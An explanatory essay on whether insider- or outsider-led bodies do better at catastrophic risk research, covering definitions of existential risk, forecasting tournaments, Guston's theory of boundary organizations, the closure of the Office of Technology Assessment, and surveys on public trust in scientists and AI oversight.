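# Insiders and outsiders as leaders of catastrophic risk research

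## Who counts as an insider or an outsider in catastrophic risk research?

Catastrophic risk research is the study of events that could do harm on a global or civilisational scale, usually nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and the misuse or failure of advanced artificial intelligence. The most extreme are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Universities, governments and private donors have set up bodies to study these dangers. Some of their leaders arrived with a scientific reputation or access to government, and others had neither. Whether this starting point matters depends on what "insider" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

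### What the research covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes outcomes that everyone survives, such as a permanent global dictatorship. In 2022 Congress put a narrower definition into Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), where an existential risk is only a risk of human extinction. It defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Definitions of extinction vary too. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, note that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer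 than 5,000 people remain.

The lower boundary is even vaguer. Global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition", according to *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that common definitions refer to the death of "a significant fraction" of all humans or a significant worldwide loss of well-being, without fixing the fraction. The choice of definition affects which bodies belong in a comparison. Willis and colleagues judge that 2°C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic for localities and regions but not for the world. They put the chance of more than 4°C, which could be globally catastrophic, below 1%. On a strict definition, much of what climate scientists tell governments is therefore not about catastrophic risk. The broad definition (harm on a global or civilisational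 scale) includes the climate bodies, which, unlike the AI bodies, have dealt with governments for decades.

Research bodies in this area assess, warn, test and advise, usually in some combination. The RAND study is an assessment. Congress required the government to examine a list of threats and to report again every ten years, and RAND's analysts reviewed the literature on six of them. The campaign by atomic scientists after the Second World War was a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models by measuring how well they carry out cyberattacks. In one comparison, it found that recent models with openly published weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Bodies that advise turn any of this work into recommendations for decision-makers.

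How soon anyone can check a piece of research depends on the kind of work. A second team with the same model can repeat a cyber test within weeks, but there is no comparable way to check a warning about extinction. Even with the cyber test, how much danger the score implies remains a matter of judgement.

### Why a track record is so hard to build

Researchers who study rare disasters cannot earn trust the way weather forecasters do, by making a prediction every day and seeing it tested the next day.

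Even for supervolcanoes, where the geological record gives researchers past events to count, fifty years of observation would do little to settle a tenfold disagreement about the risk. Willis and colleagues report an annual probability of a supereruption of about 6.7 in 100,000, or roughly one every 15,000 years. Suppose a rival group thinks the true figure is ten times lower. Over fifty years, the first estimate implies a 99.67% chance of no supereruption, and the second a 99.97% chance. If none occurs, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.003.

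Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to above 80%. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. They chose not to base their assessment on probabilities, partly because the six risks arise from such different processes that a single scale would hide more than it revealed. They also said they would have low confidence in estimates for the newest and least understood risks "derived from any source for the foreseeable future". They thought structured surveys of experts would not make the numbers reliable.

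Success makes the problem worse, because when a government acts on a warning and prevents the disaster, the result looks just like a false alarm.

One possible solution is to score people on questions that resolve soon and then trust the long-range views of whoever did best. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was in part an attempt at this. Its 169 participants were specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The specialists were more pessimistic, most of all about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. The organisers suspect that people look for confirming evidence when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. In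 support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the near one, though this pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Accuracy on these questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so a good short-run record did not help in deciding whose view of the year 2100 to trust.

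The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, against 8.6% from the specialists, and AI systems reached it that July. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%. This is only modest evidence in the specialists' favour, because four benchmarks are few and they measure how fast AI improves rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe.

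So legislators, journalists and other scientists rarely have a track record to judge by. Instead, they consider what post the speaker holds, which colleagues vouch for them, who appointed them, and what information they have had access to. Whether someone is an insider therefore matters more here than in a field like bridge engineering.

### Three things people mean by "insider"

The first meaning is scientific standing, or recognition by researchers in the relevant field through posts, publications and peers. It is fairly clear who those researchers are in climate science, but not in existential risk. Jehn and colleagues, several of whom work at the institutes they were counting, found that existential risk research grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Many of the most prolific authors worked at four institutions, authors in the United States and Britain contributed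 about 60% of publications, and no journal served the whole field. A researcher can become prominent in such a small group without being known to any virologist or machine-learning researcher. From here on, "scientific standing" therefore has the stricter meaning of recognition by specialists in the subject concerned.

Official access is a recognised route into government, such as an appointment, a legal mandate or regular consultation. RAND had official access for its 2024 assessment because it runs a research centre under contract to the Department of Homeland Security, and the department asked for the work. People with access often have scientific standing too, because officials tend to consult people whom scientists respect, but a minister can appoint someone who lacks it.

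A research body may also have industry ties, meaning that it receives funding, staff, data or permission from the companies or laboratories it studies. These ties are hard to do without in AI. A climate scientist can measure the atmosphere without asking anybody, but an evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased AI model needs its developer to agree. The AI Security Institute tells prospective recruits about its "priority access to top models" and its senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such ties bring knowledge that no outsider could get from published papers, but they also create a risk of capture, in which a body comes to serve those it should be examining.

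A body is insider-led if its leaders began with scientific standing, official access or both, and outsider-led if they began with neither. Industry ties do not decide the label, because closeness to the AI companies and closeness to the state can have opposite effects on who believes a body, and using one word for both would hide that difference. A group of former AI company employees who can test the newest models is therefore outsider-led if neither the relevant scientists nor any government recognises it.

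The terms "insider" and "outsider" have an older use in political science. Marsh, Toke and colleagues (2009), in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, credit the distinction to Wyn Grant, who developed it for British pressure groups in 1978. Grant defined insider groups as those with close access to officials. Outsider groups either cannot get such access or do not want it; Amnesty International, for instance, has kept its distance from governments to look neutral. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, objected that the scheme does not separate a group's strategy from its status. This is a good objection, because a group can lobby politely for years without getting a hearing, while a group that holds mass protests may still get to meet the minister.

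Grant later accepted, in *Pressure Politics* (2004), that changes in British politics had exposed the insider/outsider distinction to new criticisms, but held that it kept some validity. *Pressure Groups* (Grant, 2005) discussed the argument that outsiders may help to set the political agenda, using obesity and divorced fathers' access to their children as examples. If so, a group can change what governments discuss before any official will meet it.

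Grant's distinction uses a single scale, which is roughly what official access means here. One scale may be enough for pressure groups. Ministers listen to a farmers' union because farmers matter, and nobody expects it to be neutral about farm prices. But a research body needs to be believed about the facts, so its standing among scientists needs a separate scale. Grant's labels can also change as a group gains or loses access to government, whereas "insider-led" refers to where the leaders stood when the body began. Otherwise the comparison would be circular, because any outsider who succeeded would become an insider and insiders would come out ahead by definition.

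### Eight bodies at their founding

In practice, the three measures can give different results for the same body. The ratings below are rough judgements about each body's first leaders and arrangements, and several bodies later changed considerably.

| Body and founding year | Scientific standing | Official access | Industry ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (1986) | High, in climate science | Indirect, through international sponsors | None known |
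| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, IPCC (1988) | High, in climate science | Direct, with governments as members | None formal |
| US Energy Department's Climate Working Group (2025) | Disputed by most climate scientists | Direct, chosen by the energy secretary | None formal |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (1998) | High, in public health | Strong, through founders' government service | None known |
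| Future of Humanity Institute (2005) | In philosophy only | None | None known |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) | High, but mostly in other fields | Informal, through a founder in the House of Lords | Seed money from a technology investor |
| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | Mixed | Direct, inside a government department | Voluntary model access, former company staff |
| METR, an AI evaluator (2022) | Limited, mostly within AI safety | None formal | Model access, former company staff |

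The two early climate bodies and the Johns Hopkins center are insider-led by any definition. The Climate Working Group counts as insider-led only because of its official access, so it is a useful test of how much such access matters without the agreement of scientists. The AI Security Institute also counts as insider-led mainly because it is part of government. The Future of Humanity Institute and METR are both outsider-led but have little else in common. METR depended from the start on AI companies for the models it examined, while the Oxford institute had no such dependence.

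The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, is hard to classify. One of its three founders was the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords, so it probably meets the definition of insider-led. But Rees and the other two founders had no more standing among machine-learning researchers than Bostrom had.

A list like this also leaves out every group that tried to warn of a risk but found no money or no audience. Most of those groups were probably outsiders, so the table cannot show how often outsiders succeed.

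### Credibility, influence and survival

Leadership could affect three outcomes, and each leaves different traces.

A research body is credible when its peers and the users of its work believe it. Other researchers show this belief when they cite the body's work, adopt its methods, or repeat its tests and accept the result. Users show it when they rely on a finding, especially one they did not want. The two groups can disagree, so calling an institute credible means little without saying who believes it. Citation counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are not very good evidence. Jehn and colleagues concede that there is "no unified measure of impact", and use citations and a database's relevance score instead. By those measures the leading names are Bostrom and Toby Ord, who both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Milan Ćirković. This shows that other authors who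 write about existential risk read their work, but not that a health ministry would.

Influence is a traceable link between something the body produced and a decision by an official or a company, with some reason to think the decision would otherwise have gone differently. A clause amended after testimony would count, as would a product release delayed after a failed test. Adopting the body's terminology is weaker evidence. Bostrom, a philosopher, coined "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, Congress wrote the term into law twenty years later, and the RAND assessment that followed discusses his definition at length. The term in the law plainly came from Bostrom's paper, but Congress dropped half of its original meaning, and the sequence alone does not show that Bostrom or the Oxford institute caused anyone to vote for the law.

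Survival here means that an organisation keeps its staff, mandate and freedom to publish, which it can lose while still existing in name. By its own account, the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, but its host faculty had stopped it from raising funds or hiring in 2020, so it could not replace anyone who left in its last years. A government unit can decline less noticeably if it keeps its budget and offices while ministers decide which of its findings the public may see. Comparing staff numbers, the text of the mandate and the list of publications from year to year will usually reveal such a change before any announcement does.

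## What does the theory of boundary organizations predict?

A body that studies catastrophic risks needs scientists to believe its work and officials to use it, and often to fund it. Scientists and officials want different things, so a body that pleases one group can easily lose the other's support. The American policy scholar David Guston set out the theory of boundary organizations around 2000 to explain how a single body can keep the support of both. He combined a sociological account of how people separate science from non-science with an economic account of what goes wrong when one party hands a task to another.

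### Drawing the line around science

Philosophers have long looked for the feature that makes something science. Karl Popper proposed that evidence must be able to prove a scientific claim false, and Thomas Kuhn pointed to researchers' shared assumptions about how to do their work. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn instead studied where people draw the line between science and non-science in practice, and what they gain by drawing it there. He called drawing this line boundary work. Scientists do it when they expel a fraud or dismiss a pseudo-science, which protects their authority to say what is true about nature. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, quotes Gieryn's later summary: "Essentialists do boundary-work; constructivists watch it get done." Essentialists think science has a fixed defining feature, while constructivists study it as a social activity like other professions.

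Official advice involves a lot of boundary work. When a ministry treats the safe level of a chemical as a scientific question rather than a political one, it effectively gives the decision to its advisers instead of the minister. The RAND analysts who declined to base their 2024 risk assessment on probabilities were also doing boundary work, because they were deciding which statements their science could support.

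Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientific advisory committees of US regulatory agencies and found that policy making became harder where participants insisted on strictly separating the scientists' job of establishing facts from the politicians' job of choosing what to do about them, and easier where they deliberately blurred the two. But her cases varied, and Guston points out that they don't show how to find the right amount of blurring. With too much, politicians can distort the science, or experts can pass off their own preferences as findings. Guston wanted to know what keeps the boundary reasonably stable while people continue to argue over it.

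### Why politicians cannot check the work

Guston took the other half of the theory from economics. In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent. The agent usually knows more about the task than the principal does, which causes two problems. Before delegating, the principal may pick the wrong agent because it cannot tell the candidates apart. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy health cover are often those most likely to fall ill. After delegating, the principal cannot see what the agent is doing, so the agent may neglect the task or cheat. This is called moral hazard, and the standard example is the owner of an insured building who is tempted to burn it down.

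Governments have trouble controlling the scientists they fund. In 1884 the geologist John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that researchers had to keep changing their methods, which made it "impossible to directly restrict or control these operations by law". Powell was arguing for leaving scientists alone, but a legislator could equally take this as a reason to worry, because a researcher might do careless work, invent results, or spend a grant on a more interesting project than the one the government paid for.

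*Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes a simple model by van der Meulen that shows why the relationship between a government and a research group tends to be unstable. The government can either trust the group or pay to monitor it, and the group can either do the agreed work or drift into something else. If the government trusts the group, the group gains by drifting. If the group drifts, the government gains by monitoring it. A monitored group does better to comply, but once it complies, the government can save money by trusting it again. One side always has a reason to change course, so none of the four combinations lasts. The two sides can still settle into cooperation if they expect to deal with each other for many years, and an intermediary such as a funding agency can help them do so.

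For decades after the Second World War, the US government mostly trusted scientists. In *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Guston explains that this trust assumed scientists would police their own honesty and basic research would turn into useful products without further effort. Cases of scientific misconduct and a weak economy undermined these assumptions in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Congress began to add monitoring and incentives.

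Monitoring is harder still in catastrophic risk research, where a government rarely has a track record to judge by.

### One agent with two principals

Guston's answer was an organization that works for politicians and scientists at the same time. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for a boundary organization:

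1. It provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentives, for people to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
2. It involves people from both sides of the boundary, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It exists at the frontier between the social worlds of politics and science, but has "distinct lines of accountability to each".

A boundary object is something that scientists and politicians can each use for their own purposes without agreeing on what it means. For example, a scientist can use a patent to show that she made a discovery first, and a politician can use it as evidence that public research produces useful results. A standardized package combines boundary objects with shared methods and is strong enough to change how both groups work.

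Guston's main case was the Office of Technology Transfer at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In 1980 and 1986, Congress passed laws giving publicly funded researchers and their institutions a share in the rights to their inventions, hoping that more discoveries would reach the market. Few biologists know how to file a patent or negotiate with a drug company, so the office employed lawyers and licensing specialists alongside scientists. They secured the patents and found firms to use them. Researchers received royalties and industrial contacts, and Congress could use the number of patents and licences and the royalty income to judge whether its funding was producing anything.

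The office also changed how the two sides dealt with each other. At first, a working group negotiated every cooperative research agreement with a company from scratch, but the office eventually wrote a model agreement as a starting point for later projects. Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, concluded that the office stabilized the boundary because it succeeded as an agent for both politicians and scientists. But even repeated follow-up by Congress did not ensure that scientists who helped with technology transfer got credit for it when they were considered for promotion.

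A boundary organization is accountable to two principals when each supplies something it needs and could withhold it. Politicians who demand too much will drive away the scientists whose cooperation they are paying for, and scientists who ignore the politicians will lose the money. Guston compares this to James Madison's idea of using rival interests to check each other. These checks can fail, letting either side capture the organization. Braun and Guston describe research councils, which distribute public grants, as coming close to capture by scientists after the war and, increasingly, by politicians later. They expect either kind of capture to destabilize the relationship between scientists and politicians.

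### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Guston's theory is mostly about organizations and says little about what makes a particular report useful. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, filled this gap with three attributes that users look for. Information is credible if users find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a decision they actually face, and arrives in time. It is legitimate if they think that the people who produced it were unbiased and gave fair consideration to everyone's interests and values. All three are judgements by particular audiences, so a state geologist's map of groundwater can be credible to the state government and not to the farmers who live above the water. (Experiments on credibility test how such judgements form.)

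Cash and colleagues argue that a report will fail with an audience if it falls below a minimum on any one of the three attributes, however well it does on the other two. They give the Global Biodiversity Assessment as an example of a lack of salience. Scientists wrote it for governments that had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had trouble with legitimacy, because developing countries objected that few of their scientists took part.

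Improving one attribute can damage another. If researchers let officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more relevant, but critics may suspect political influence. Isolating the researchers protects their credibility but makes their work less likely to be relevant. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution from vehicles, illustrates this trade-off. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, which distrusted each other's science, each paid half of its budget of about $6 million. The sponsors approved the members of its board, which then acted independently. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993, it found that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The institute then widened its board, its sponsorship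 and its range of topics.

The attributes can also reinforce each other, as Cash and colleagues found on the US Great Plains, where farmers were draining a huge aquifer. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers said what they wanted to know, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists built a model and put it through peer review, and local technicians supplied measurements from wells. Bringing in the farmers made the model more relevant, and more believable because they knew the local conditions. Several water districts in Texas had no such arrangement. By the late 1990s they were ready to restrict pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their voters. The comparison is useful because it includes a failure, though the two places surely differed in other ways.

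The manager of the Nebraska water district and an adviser from the state university's extension service made this cooperation work. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), an article from the same research programme, identifies three functions of this kind of go-between: communication, translation and mediation. Communication means regular contact in both directions, so that users can shape the research before it is finished. Translation means putting technical findings into words users understand, and turning users' worries into questions researchers can answer. Mediation is needed when the parties understand each other but still disagree, for instance about whose problem the model should address first.

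### When the principals are many governments

Clark Miller, a contributor to the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, thought the theory made politics and science look too uniform. He studied the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, a committee of government representatives that the UN climate convention created in 1992. Its official job was to give scientific advice, but its delegates acted more like a legislative subcommittee. They asked other bodies for advice, judged how useful it was and negotiated over the rules for producing more.

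Miller called this work hybrid management, because it deals with facts and values that nobody can fully separate. Even for a seemingly technical document such as a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions, governments first have to agree on what to count and how. In Miller's account, the committee helps to build such mixed standards and exposes the assumptions hidden in scientific claims. It also decides which institution should handle which question, coordinates the work between them, and vouches for the result to audiences that disagree about what counts as proof. It works by consensus, so any country can in effect block progress, and even small sceptical groups get a hearing.

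He drew two conclusions against Guston. The first is that bodies on the same side of the boundary can differ as much as scientists differ from politicians, so "politics" is not a single principal that an organization can please. The second is that Guston's account makes boundary organizations look weak and dependent, whereas a committee that decides how countries must count their emissions has considerable power over both scientists and governments. The first conclusion matters for catastrophic risks because a researcher with excellent access in Washington may have none in Beijing or Delhi.

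### The Office of Technology Assessment

The workshop report used another American body, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as an example of how answering to opposing sides can keep an organization stable, although Congress had already closed the OTA by then.

Congress founded the office in 1972, mainly because legislators wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch, according to Kunkle (1995) in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*. One congressman complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in government agencies. The office was insider-led because it had official access through a legal mandate and a board of legislators. Six board members came from each chamber, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents,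 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment learned caution early. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, the former assistant director Peter Blair recalls that only the first assessment made policy recommendations. Afterwards the office described the likely consequences of different options and left the choice to Congress. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set priorities by anticipating problems, but the committee chairmen on the board saw this as a threat to the studies they wanted immediately. He lasted less than a year, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). His successor, Jack Gibbons, concentrated on serving the committees and avoiding controversy.

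The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), explained this behaviour by the institution's structure. He argued that experts' strategy depends on whom they serve, and that working close to politics does not by itself make them partisan. An adviser with a single political master may gain from loyalty, but the office served many committees and both parties, so it stayed neutral to avoid making enemies who could threaten its survival. This strategy worked for a long time. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, and attributed this largely to "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

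Neutral reports could still be useful. When Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, committee staff from both sides asked the office to model how particular provisions would affect particular states. The report and the modelling were boundary objects in Guston's sense, because opponents could use the same analysis for different ends.

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994. The new Congress cut off the office's funding, and the office closed on 30 September 1995. Observers disagree about why. Critics in Congress said the office was slow and duplicated work that other agencies could do. The Washington Monthly attributes the closure to a political grudge. Some Republicans had resented the office's reports of the 1980s, which cast doubt on whether President Reagan's planned missile defences would work, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, described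 the office's staff as largely liberal Democrats. Blair thinks the missile reports were not the main reason. He points out that the office's supporters were committee leaders rather than ordinary members, and that about a third of the members were new and did not know what the office was. The new majority had also promised to shrink government, and closing the office let it claim to have eliminated a whole agency while cutting only about 1% of the legislative budget.

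Blair had worked at the Office of Technology Assessment and may prefer an explanation that does not involve bias. But his account fits what happened to a larger congressional agency, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. It lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998 but survived. Bimber observed that the Office of Technology Assessment was less formally built into the work of Congress than the other congressional agencies, so members could do without it more easily.

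The closure counts against the theory more than the workshop report suggests. The report treats it mainly as a sacrifice to budget cutting, which would make it bad luck. In Guston's theory, a boundary organization stays stable because it answers to both politicians and scientists, but the two principals he identified in this case were the Democratic and Republican parties. Although they disagreed about policy, both acted through the same legislature, which supplied all of the office's money. Scientists respected the office but had no way to keep it open. Neutrality kept either party from punishing the office for helping the other, but it did not protect the office when the people who controlled the budget were indifferent. The case therefore supports a narrower version of the theory, in which two principals make an organization safer only if either could keep it going for a while without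 the other.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019 the House voted to spend $6 million reviving it, but the final budget left the money out. The renamed Government Accountability Office took over part of the work, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then setting up a dedicated science and technology office.

### Objections and replies

Guston says that both principals judge a boundary organization's success, and that a successful one pleases them both and remains stable. It is unclear what evidence would count against this theory, because any organization's survival or closure can be attributed to whether it pleased both principals. An organization could also please them both by telling politicians what they want to hear and funding scientists to do whatever they like. Boissin (2009), in *Boundary Organizations*, notes that researchers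 had accepted the theory's central hypothesis from observing existing organizations, although nobody had formally proved it. He tried to test it with a computer simulation of 200 experts in two fields. When he allowed 10% of them to talk with experts in the other field, the number of distinct opinions at the end fell by 22%. But the simulated experts had no facts to discover, so the result shows that go-betweens can produce agreement, not that the agreement is more likely to be right.

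The workshop participants saw part of the problem. Charles Powers, who helped found the Health Effects Institute, argued that a true boundary organization must put competent truth-seeking above its own survival. William Clark wanted outside reviewers to check whether one of the principals had "stolen the agenda". These are good replies as long as someone measures truth-seeking separately from survival, for instance by looking for findings that the organization published even though a sponsor disliked them. Cash and colleagues' comparison of Nebraska and Texas also helps, because it includes a place where the go-betweens were missing.

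Another complaint is that the theory grew out of stable institutions in rich countries. Clark, Tomich, Guston and colleagues conceded in *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (2010) that most of the evidence came from single cases in Europe and North America. They then studied a research programme on tropical forests with sites in the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Southeast Asia, and found six kinds of boundary work. These differed in whether the knowledge came from one expert source or several, and in whether people wanted it for general understanding, for a decision by a single user or for bargaining among many. Each kind needed its own rules about who takes part and who answers to whom. The study considerably widens the theory's geographic range, but it does less to correct the bias towards survivors, since the programme had won an award for its work.

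Bernstein and Compagnon (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, doubt that the concept suits international organizations at all. In their view, the theory misdescribes how scientists, policy makers and other interested groups interact in such organizations, and politics is more likely to change the science than the reverse. Miller's hybrid management answers the first objection fairly well, because it starts from the assumption that science and politics are already mixed. The second is harder to answer. Guston accepted that politics would sometimes intrude into science, but thought that an equal intrusion of science into politics would balance it. Only case studies can show whether the two are equal, and a body backed by a single powerful government is an obvious place to look for an imbalance.

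### Five predictions

Guston, Cash and Miller wrote about how organizations work, not who leads them. If they are right, the leaders' background should matter most at the start, when an organization has no record and people judge it by its founders. Later, its sources of support and lines of accountability should matter more. The following predictions are inferences from their work, and each comes with a result that would count against it.

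1. Dependence on one principal endangers insider-led and outsider-led bodies alike. A body that gets its money, data or legal existence from a single source should lose staff, mandate or freedom to publish when that source turns hostile or loses interest, even if its work is good. The prediction fails if bodies with several independent sources of support do no better after such a change.

2. Strength on one measure will not make up for a serious lack on another. Leaders with official access but no scientific standing should get a hearing from officials and still fail to convince researchers. Leaders with scientific standing but no route into government should collect citations and change few decisions. If scientists come to accept a body's findings merely because a government appointed its members, the idea of thresholds is wrong.

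3. Outsider-led bodies that last will borrow standing early and make things that both sides can use, such as a test, a dataset or a legal definition. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes regional centres that did this: they gained legitimacy from respected host institutions and credibility from working with leading scientists. Outsiders who keep their influence for many years through argument and publicity alone would be evidence against this prediction.

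4. Bodies that answer to opposing principals will avoid recommendations, as the Office of Technology Assessment did after its first report. Insider-led bodies should become cautious sooner, because they have access to lose, while outsiders can afford to take sides until they gain some. The prediction fails if insiders regularly give blunt advice that one of their principals opposes and keep their position.

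5. The more governments a body serves, the more its disputes will be about who takes part and who approves the text, and the less its leaders' scientific reputation will settle them. A small group of eminent scientists that kept the confidence of many governments for decades, without giving those governments any role in its work, would show that reputation can do more than Miller's account allows.

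## Whom do the public and legislators believe?

The theory of boundary organizations assumes that audiences care who is speaking and will lose trust in a body that takes sides. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with surveys, experiments and citation counts. Most of their work is about climate scientists, protesters or science in general, and none of the studies below measures trust in an institute that works on catastrophic risk.

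### Trust in scientists as a group

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries the majority trusted scientists. Most people also wanted scientists to take a larger part in society and policymaking, which counts against the view that scientists keep the public's trust by staying out of politics. Trust varied between and within countries, partly with people's political orientation. Cologna and colleagues caution that distrust among even a small minority may affect how policymakers treat scientific evidence.

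In the United States, that minority is large and mostly on one side of politics. In a survey of 31,062 adults by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, reported by The Journalist's Resource, the share with high trust in scientists fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. It fell from 67% to 50% among Democrats and from 54% to 26% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew from 13 points to 24. This is consistent with the international result, because someone whose trust drops from high to moderate still trusts scientists. But it means a scientific reputation now counts for much less with Republicans.

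In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults and found that AI itself was not a polarized issue, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party.

All these questions asked about "scientists" in general, so it is unclear whether respondents were thinking of people like a philosopher at an institute for existential risk or an engineer who left an AI company to test its models. An insider-led body with scientific standing can probably claim some of the trust people place in scientists, while an outsider-led body first has to persuade people that its staff are scientists.

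### What a scientist loses by taking sides

Many scientists worry that they will lose this trust if they recommend a policy. John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), using an invented climate scientist called Dave Wilson. One of the team described the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. In the summer of 2014, American adults read a short biography of Wilson and one of several Facebook posts by him, and the researchers compared how credible the readers of each post found him.

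Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes a study with a nationally representative sample of 1,235 people. Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or even made one specific recommendation. It fell only when he advocated building new nuclear power plants.

So people seem to have reacted to the particular position Wilson took, not to his taking one. The experiment doesn't show why nuclear power was different. Some readers may have thought the plants dangerous, and others may have found it odd for a climate scientist to want them. The experiment could also have missed small losses from the other posts, because only a fraction of the 1,235 readers saw each post. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in an accompanying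 commentary but warned against taking them as "a green light" to say anything without considering the consequences.

The result also bears on the caution of the Office of Technology Assessment, which stopped making recommendations after its first report. Kotcher's readers had nothing at stake and no power over Wilson, whereas the office feared committee chairmen who had interests at stake and power over the office. A research body that avoids recommendations may therefore do so because of the politicians who fund it, when the public would have tolerated much more advocacy.

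### Who should judge whether AI is safe?

Most Americans want someone independent to check AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% would require a third party to review the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. Gallup also found that majorities favour testing by independent experts.

Respondents agree much less about who the checker should be, and their answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The table below covers Verasight's poll, Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) and a RAND survey that Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) describe in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*.

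| Survey of US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 people | Whom do you trust most for guidance on AI safety? | AI researchers at universities and international bodies near the top; one in five trust nobody |
| Sargent and colleagues, spring 2025, 2,000 people | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | "None of the above" first, then partnerships between countries or between government and business |
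| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 people | Do you trust the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model is safe? | Not familiar enough to say 56%, government 30%, Anthropic 14% |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Whom do you trust to use AI responsibly? | AI companies at a net −14, with the federal government lower still |

Respondents favored the government over the company by two to one in Verasight's poll, but favored the companies over the government in Fathom's and Morning Consult's. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because someone can want the government to be able to overrule a company about a dangerous model and still doubt that the government would run AI well.

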